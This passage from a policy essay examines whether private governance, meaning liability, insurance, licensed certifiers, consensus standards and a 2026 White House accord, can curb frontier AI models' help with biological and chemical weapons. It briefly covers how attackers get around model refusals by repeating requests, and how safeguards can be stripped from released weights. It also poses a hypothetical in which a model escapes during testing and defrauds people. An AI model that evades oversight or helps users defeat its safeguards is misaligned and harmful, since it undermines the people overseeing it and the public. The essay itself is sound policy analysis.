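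NSTM-6 moves part of this work into the government by making NIST responsible for the list and the method of deciding what belongs on it. S. 3741 would go a little further by letting suppliers ask officials for help with ambiguous results. However, NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on its funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, said that the agency had a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding. If the list is late or vague, in October 2027 suppliers will still face the dilemma that Beal and Alexanian describe, and their certificates will depend on how they resolve it.

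## Whether the conditions hold for developers of frontier AI

A DNA supplier can refuse to make a dangerous gene, but an attacker also needs to know which gene to order and how to use it. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might supply that knowledge, or the equivalent for a chemical weapon. These models are a dual-use technology because one that can explain a laboratory method to a biology student can also explain it to an attacker. The developer is the supplier, and anyone who sends the model a request is a buyer.

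Engelhardt and Maurer's model predates frontier AI, so applying its conditions to AI developers is an inference. The comparison is still useful because these developers have written their own safety rules, and several writers have proposed that private bodies regulate them.

### The rules developers have written

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks. These documents list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the company's tests for them, and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Each company writes its own framework and largely judges for itself whether it has complied.

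Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. Trout thinks the Forum could grow into an industry body whose members police one another, but that it is still very far from resembling the nuclear operators' institute. He cites press reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model.

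Outsiders can check some AI safeguards more easily than DNA screening. Testing a DNA supplier means placing a suspicious order, while anyone can send a released model a dangerous request and see how it responds. By Shapiro's reasoning, this should make cheating less tempting, because customers would find out sooner. But outsiders cannot use such requests to test models that a company uses only internally, or to check how well it protects its models from theft.

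### Whether developers could pay for a disaster

Some AI developers are among the richest companies in the world, so they seem not to be judgement-proof. Trout tested this in 2025 by asking which developers could survive a $20 billion judgement. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the start-ups probably could not. OpenAI was a harder case. Investors had valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing money and would have had to raise cash from investors, who might panic and refuse.

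Trout chose $20 billion because it is the most that insurers will cover. A weapon could do far more harm than that. The table applies the formula from the DNA example to developers of different sizes, but it shows only the pattern because nobody knows how quickly spending on AI safeguards reduces the risk.

| What the developer could lose | Spends on safeguards if the harm is $1 trillion | Spends on safeguards if the harm is $10 trillion |
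|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $16 million | $16 million |
| $300 billion | $54 million | $54 million |
| $3 trillion | $99 million | $172 million |
| All the harm | $99 million | $315 million |

A high valuation gives a start-up's owners a reason to be careful, but it does not guarantee that victims would be compensated. Most of the company's assets are software and staff, and the staff can leave for a competitor, so a bankrupt developer might pay out little even though its owners had lost their entire stake.

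This matters only if courts hold the developer liable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks American tort law almost certainly applies to developers for some harms, and that courts or legislatures will work out which. The fertiliser makers escaped liability because judges thought the bombings too remote to foresee. A developer whose own framework lists biological weapons would find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, although a court could still decide that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. The largest developers therefore seem to meet the theory's conditions on wealth and legal exposure better than DNA suppliers do.

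Trout doubts that money is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. They believe they are racing for an enormous market and perhaps for control of a technology that will decide humanity's future. In that race, a company gains customers by making its model more reliable, but gains almost nothing by preventing a rare catastrophe.

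### Who could act as an anchor firm

Maurer's theory also requires big customers, and suppliers with high fixed costs and thin margins. AI developers have high fixed costs. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about 150 percent of its revenue. But a few large developers sell to a great many customers, the reverse of the DNA market, so hardly any customer could ruin a developer by leaving. OpenAI also lost about $5 billion that year, and investors covered the loss. A start-up in this position depends most on its investors, who tend to press for fast growth.

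Governments are large enough customers to try setting standards through what they buy. A 2025 executive order already requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. To help prevent weapons use, an agency would have to insist on safeguards for all of a developer's customers, because an attacker won't be using the government's copy.

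Cloud providers have a different kind of power because they sell developers the computing capacity to train and run models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for these companies to check who their customers are, keep records and enforce rules. This would be easiest with the few customers who rent thousands of chips for months to train a model. Once a model is in use, the provider handles a very large number of small, automated requests, and inspecting them would intrude on users' privacy. The largest cloud companies also develop models or own stakes in developers, so they would be policing their rivals and their own investments.

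Trout reports that developers can hardly do business with large corporate customers without ordinary liability and cyber insurance, which shows that corporate buyers can change developers' behaviour when the change protects the buyers. But a bank that wants protection from a model leaking its data gains much less from a rule that stops strangers asking the same model about pathogens. The bank would care if it expected a disaster to close the whole AI industry, but it might still leave other customers to insist on safeguards, as a drug company may do when buying DNA.

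If none of these buyers acts as an anchor, the critical mass of strict buyers may never form. High fixed costs normally reduce the critical mass needed, but they don't reduce it much here because investors cover some developers' losses and other developers give their models away.

### Released models and foreign developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. Ball points out that these developers usually can't monitor how people use the copies, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Ansari concludes that rules enforced through the big cloud companies would leave these models ungoverned.

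Weakest-link risk is therefore worse here than in the DNA trade. A lax DNA supplier is dangerous only while it operates, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Chinese companies such as Alibaba release strong models for download, and a private standard among American firms doesn't bind them. Foreign buyers can put little pressure on a company that gives its product away. Even so, Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he warned that this could change with the next generation of models.

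Even if all the leading developers complied fully, they would probably only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Ball estimates that an ability available at high cost today becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Smaller developers can then afford it, including some that haven't signed anything. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for example by closing the gaps in DNA screening.

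Even when a model stays on the developer's own computers, an attacker can easily repeat a request. If safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 versions of a request has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer closes the account after the first blocked request, the chance falls to 1 percent, provided that the attacker can't open another. As with DNA orders, safeguards work much better when a refusal ends the attempt, so developers would gain from warning one another about suspicious users. Ball notes that sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law, and wants an outside body to handle it.

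### Whether fear of a backlash is enough

Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer, including careful ones. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and anti-nuclear movements grew stronger as far away as Germany and Switzerland. He thinks a comparable AI disaster could shrink or destroy the industry and deprive consumers of the technology's benefits for a generation.

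He sees two reasons why developers won't respond well by themselves. First, a careless developer gains the whole advantage of cutting corners but shares the damage with its competitors. Second, if many developers decide independently whether a powerful model is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first, even if they all have good intentions.

The nuclear industry overcame this problem only after an accident. Trout observes that reactor owners set up no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although Congress had made them share the cost of one another's disasters in 1975. Reactor owners also faced little competition, whereas AI developers compete fiercely.

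Governments may also be reluctant to shut AI down. Trout notes that American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated the industry as critical to the economy and national security. A developer that expects a rescue has less to fear. Trout accepts that a bailout and a crackdown are to some extent alternatives. If governments chose a bailout, Engelhardt and Maurer's τ would stay close to 1 even after a disaster, and the motive they rely on would largely disappear.

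Fear of a backlash could also lead developers to support precautions that other industries pay for. The heads of several AI companies signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to require DNA screening. Such a law would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used, and DNA suppliers would pay most of the cost.

### Insurers as regulators

Trout proposes insurance as a way to make developers act together. He argues that insurers reduce harm when firms have poor incentives of their own and the insurer can see and influence their behavior. He finds little need for insurers to play this role in everyday failures, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy, because customers punish unreliable products and several insurers already cover them. The need is greater for catastrophes, since existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm,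 and failures of critical infrastructure.

Under his plan, a few frontier developers would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, including chemical and biological ones, and none could use an insurer it owned alone. Insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a more expensive pool if the developers didn't. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because competitors would copy the results.

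The insured sum would do little by itself. In the DNA example, adding $2 billion to what a $300 billion company could lose raises its spending on checks by only about $180,000. Any substantial benefit would have to come from inspections and the conditions the insurer attached to its cover.

The main dispute is whether insurers would know which conditions to set. Trout discusses work by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price an individual developer's risk. Trout agrees that this is difficult, but replies that a government agency would have the same trouble because the experts work for the developers. He thinks insurers could still require particular safeguards, and that premiums based on a developer's size would at least discourage it from expanding too fast. But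 a developer's size is a poor guide to the danger from weapons, because that danger can come from a single user.

A jointly owned insurer could also keep safety standards low. If courts judge negligence by comparing a developer with its competitors, one developer's safety improvement can make the others look careless, and the insurer would pay the resulting claims. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason. He also accepts that private regulation might stop governments from building their own expertise, though he thinks the threat of public regulation can make private rules work better.

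### Regulatory markets and licensed private regulators

The idea of making private regulators compete came from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. They propose that a government decide what regulation should achieve, license private regulators, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to regulate. Clark and Hadfield argue that this keeps the political accountability that self-regulation lacks.

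They acknowledged that public reliance on private checks can go wrong, citing credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. They found private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British lawyers more encouraging.

Under this scheme, a government would find it hard to judge a private regulator of weapons risks by its results. It can count how often drones crash, but the weapons disaster it wants to prevent may never happen even if the regulator does nothing. It would have to use a substitute measure, such as the share of dangerous test requests that a model refuses, and private regulators might then concentrate on the test.

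Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, proposed a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that its customers caused by misusing a model. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

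Ball defends the protection by arguing that AI will be a platform that other activities depend on, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks making developers answer for everything people do with machine intelligence would be like making them answer for civilization itself. He also considers lawsuits a poor way to write rules, because juries with no technical knowledge would set the first standards. By his figures, only about half of the money awarded reaches victims.

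AI developers have more to lose in court than DNA suppliers, so the safe harbour should attract them more. By the earlier arithmetic, a company that could lose $250 billion would accept even the best standard in return for complete protection. But a $300 billion developer that put its chance of having to pay at 1 in 100 would accept no standard that cost more than about $10 million. Ball's bargain therefore works best if developers fear lawsuits that he thinks they shouldn't face.

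Competition between certifiers could also reward the most lenient one. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But officials might hesitate to use a penalty that would expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

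Ball suggests a variation that would suit weapons better. The protection could cover only harm below some limit, such as $500 million, with a weaker defence or none above it. An attack with a weapon of mass destruction would probably exceed the limit, so developers would still have a reason to do more than the standard required. But the scheme is voluntary, and a developer that stayed out would face only the ordinary courts.

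### Consensus standards as a second-best

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, propose that the organisations that already write technical standards for the internet, mobile networks and cybersecurity also write them for AI. Engineers, companies, academics and civil-society groups would agree on rules for building and managing AI systems, and firms would adopt them voluntarily. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" solution and concede that the standards wouldn't bind anyone, that industry could capture the process, and that the public might have too little say. But they find that government regulation, in practice, is slower, less expert and harder to extend across borders.

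That comparison is fair for most uses of AI. It is less convincing for weapons, because many of their successful examples are standards that let products work together. A manufacturer whose plug doesn't fit the common socket loses sales, so manufacturers comply without being forced. An AI model works just as well for its customers without safeguards against biological weapons, and may annoy them less because it refuses fewer innocent questions. A consensus process could define good safeguards, but another institution would have to make developers use them.

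### State laws and federal bills

American states have begun to give developers' private frameworks legal force. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises three laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

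California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. This deals with firms that sign a standard and ignore it, but it rewards developers that promise little. The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and OpenAI's projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025 is about $1 million every 40 minutes. Developers below the revenue threshold, who may include the least careful, are exempt from New York's main duties.

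Congress is considering stronger rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the definition covers models that help develop a weapon of mass destruction. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, and could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these private auditors. The arrangement resembles Ball's scheme, except that developers couldn't opt out.

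The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, which labour unions and consumer groups opposed. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none had reached the House floor. The safety rules are in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November.

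*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

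Other proposals would strengthen liability, which Ball wants to limit. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March that would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harm their systems cause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If either proposal became law, developers would have more reason to buy insurance or seek certification, so supporters of liability may do more to promote private governance than supporters of self-policing.

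### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator are each to check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee is to oversee everything.

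The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, the measures may eventually become law, which is a mild form of the threat that Segerson and Miceli think makes voluntary agreements work. That threat is hard to take seriously from an administration that prefers self-policing, so the pressure probably comes more from the states and Congress.

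The accord also has gaps in coverage. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. No foreign developer signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor checks. Chemical firms could do the same under Responsible Care, where even compulsory certification later produced no measurable improvement.

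The government still has some part in the process. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, and in October he created a federal task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Task force members met the six companies on 3 December, and each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so the auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against.
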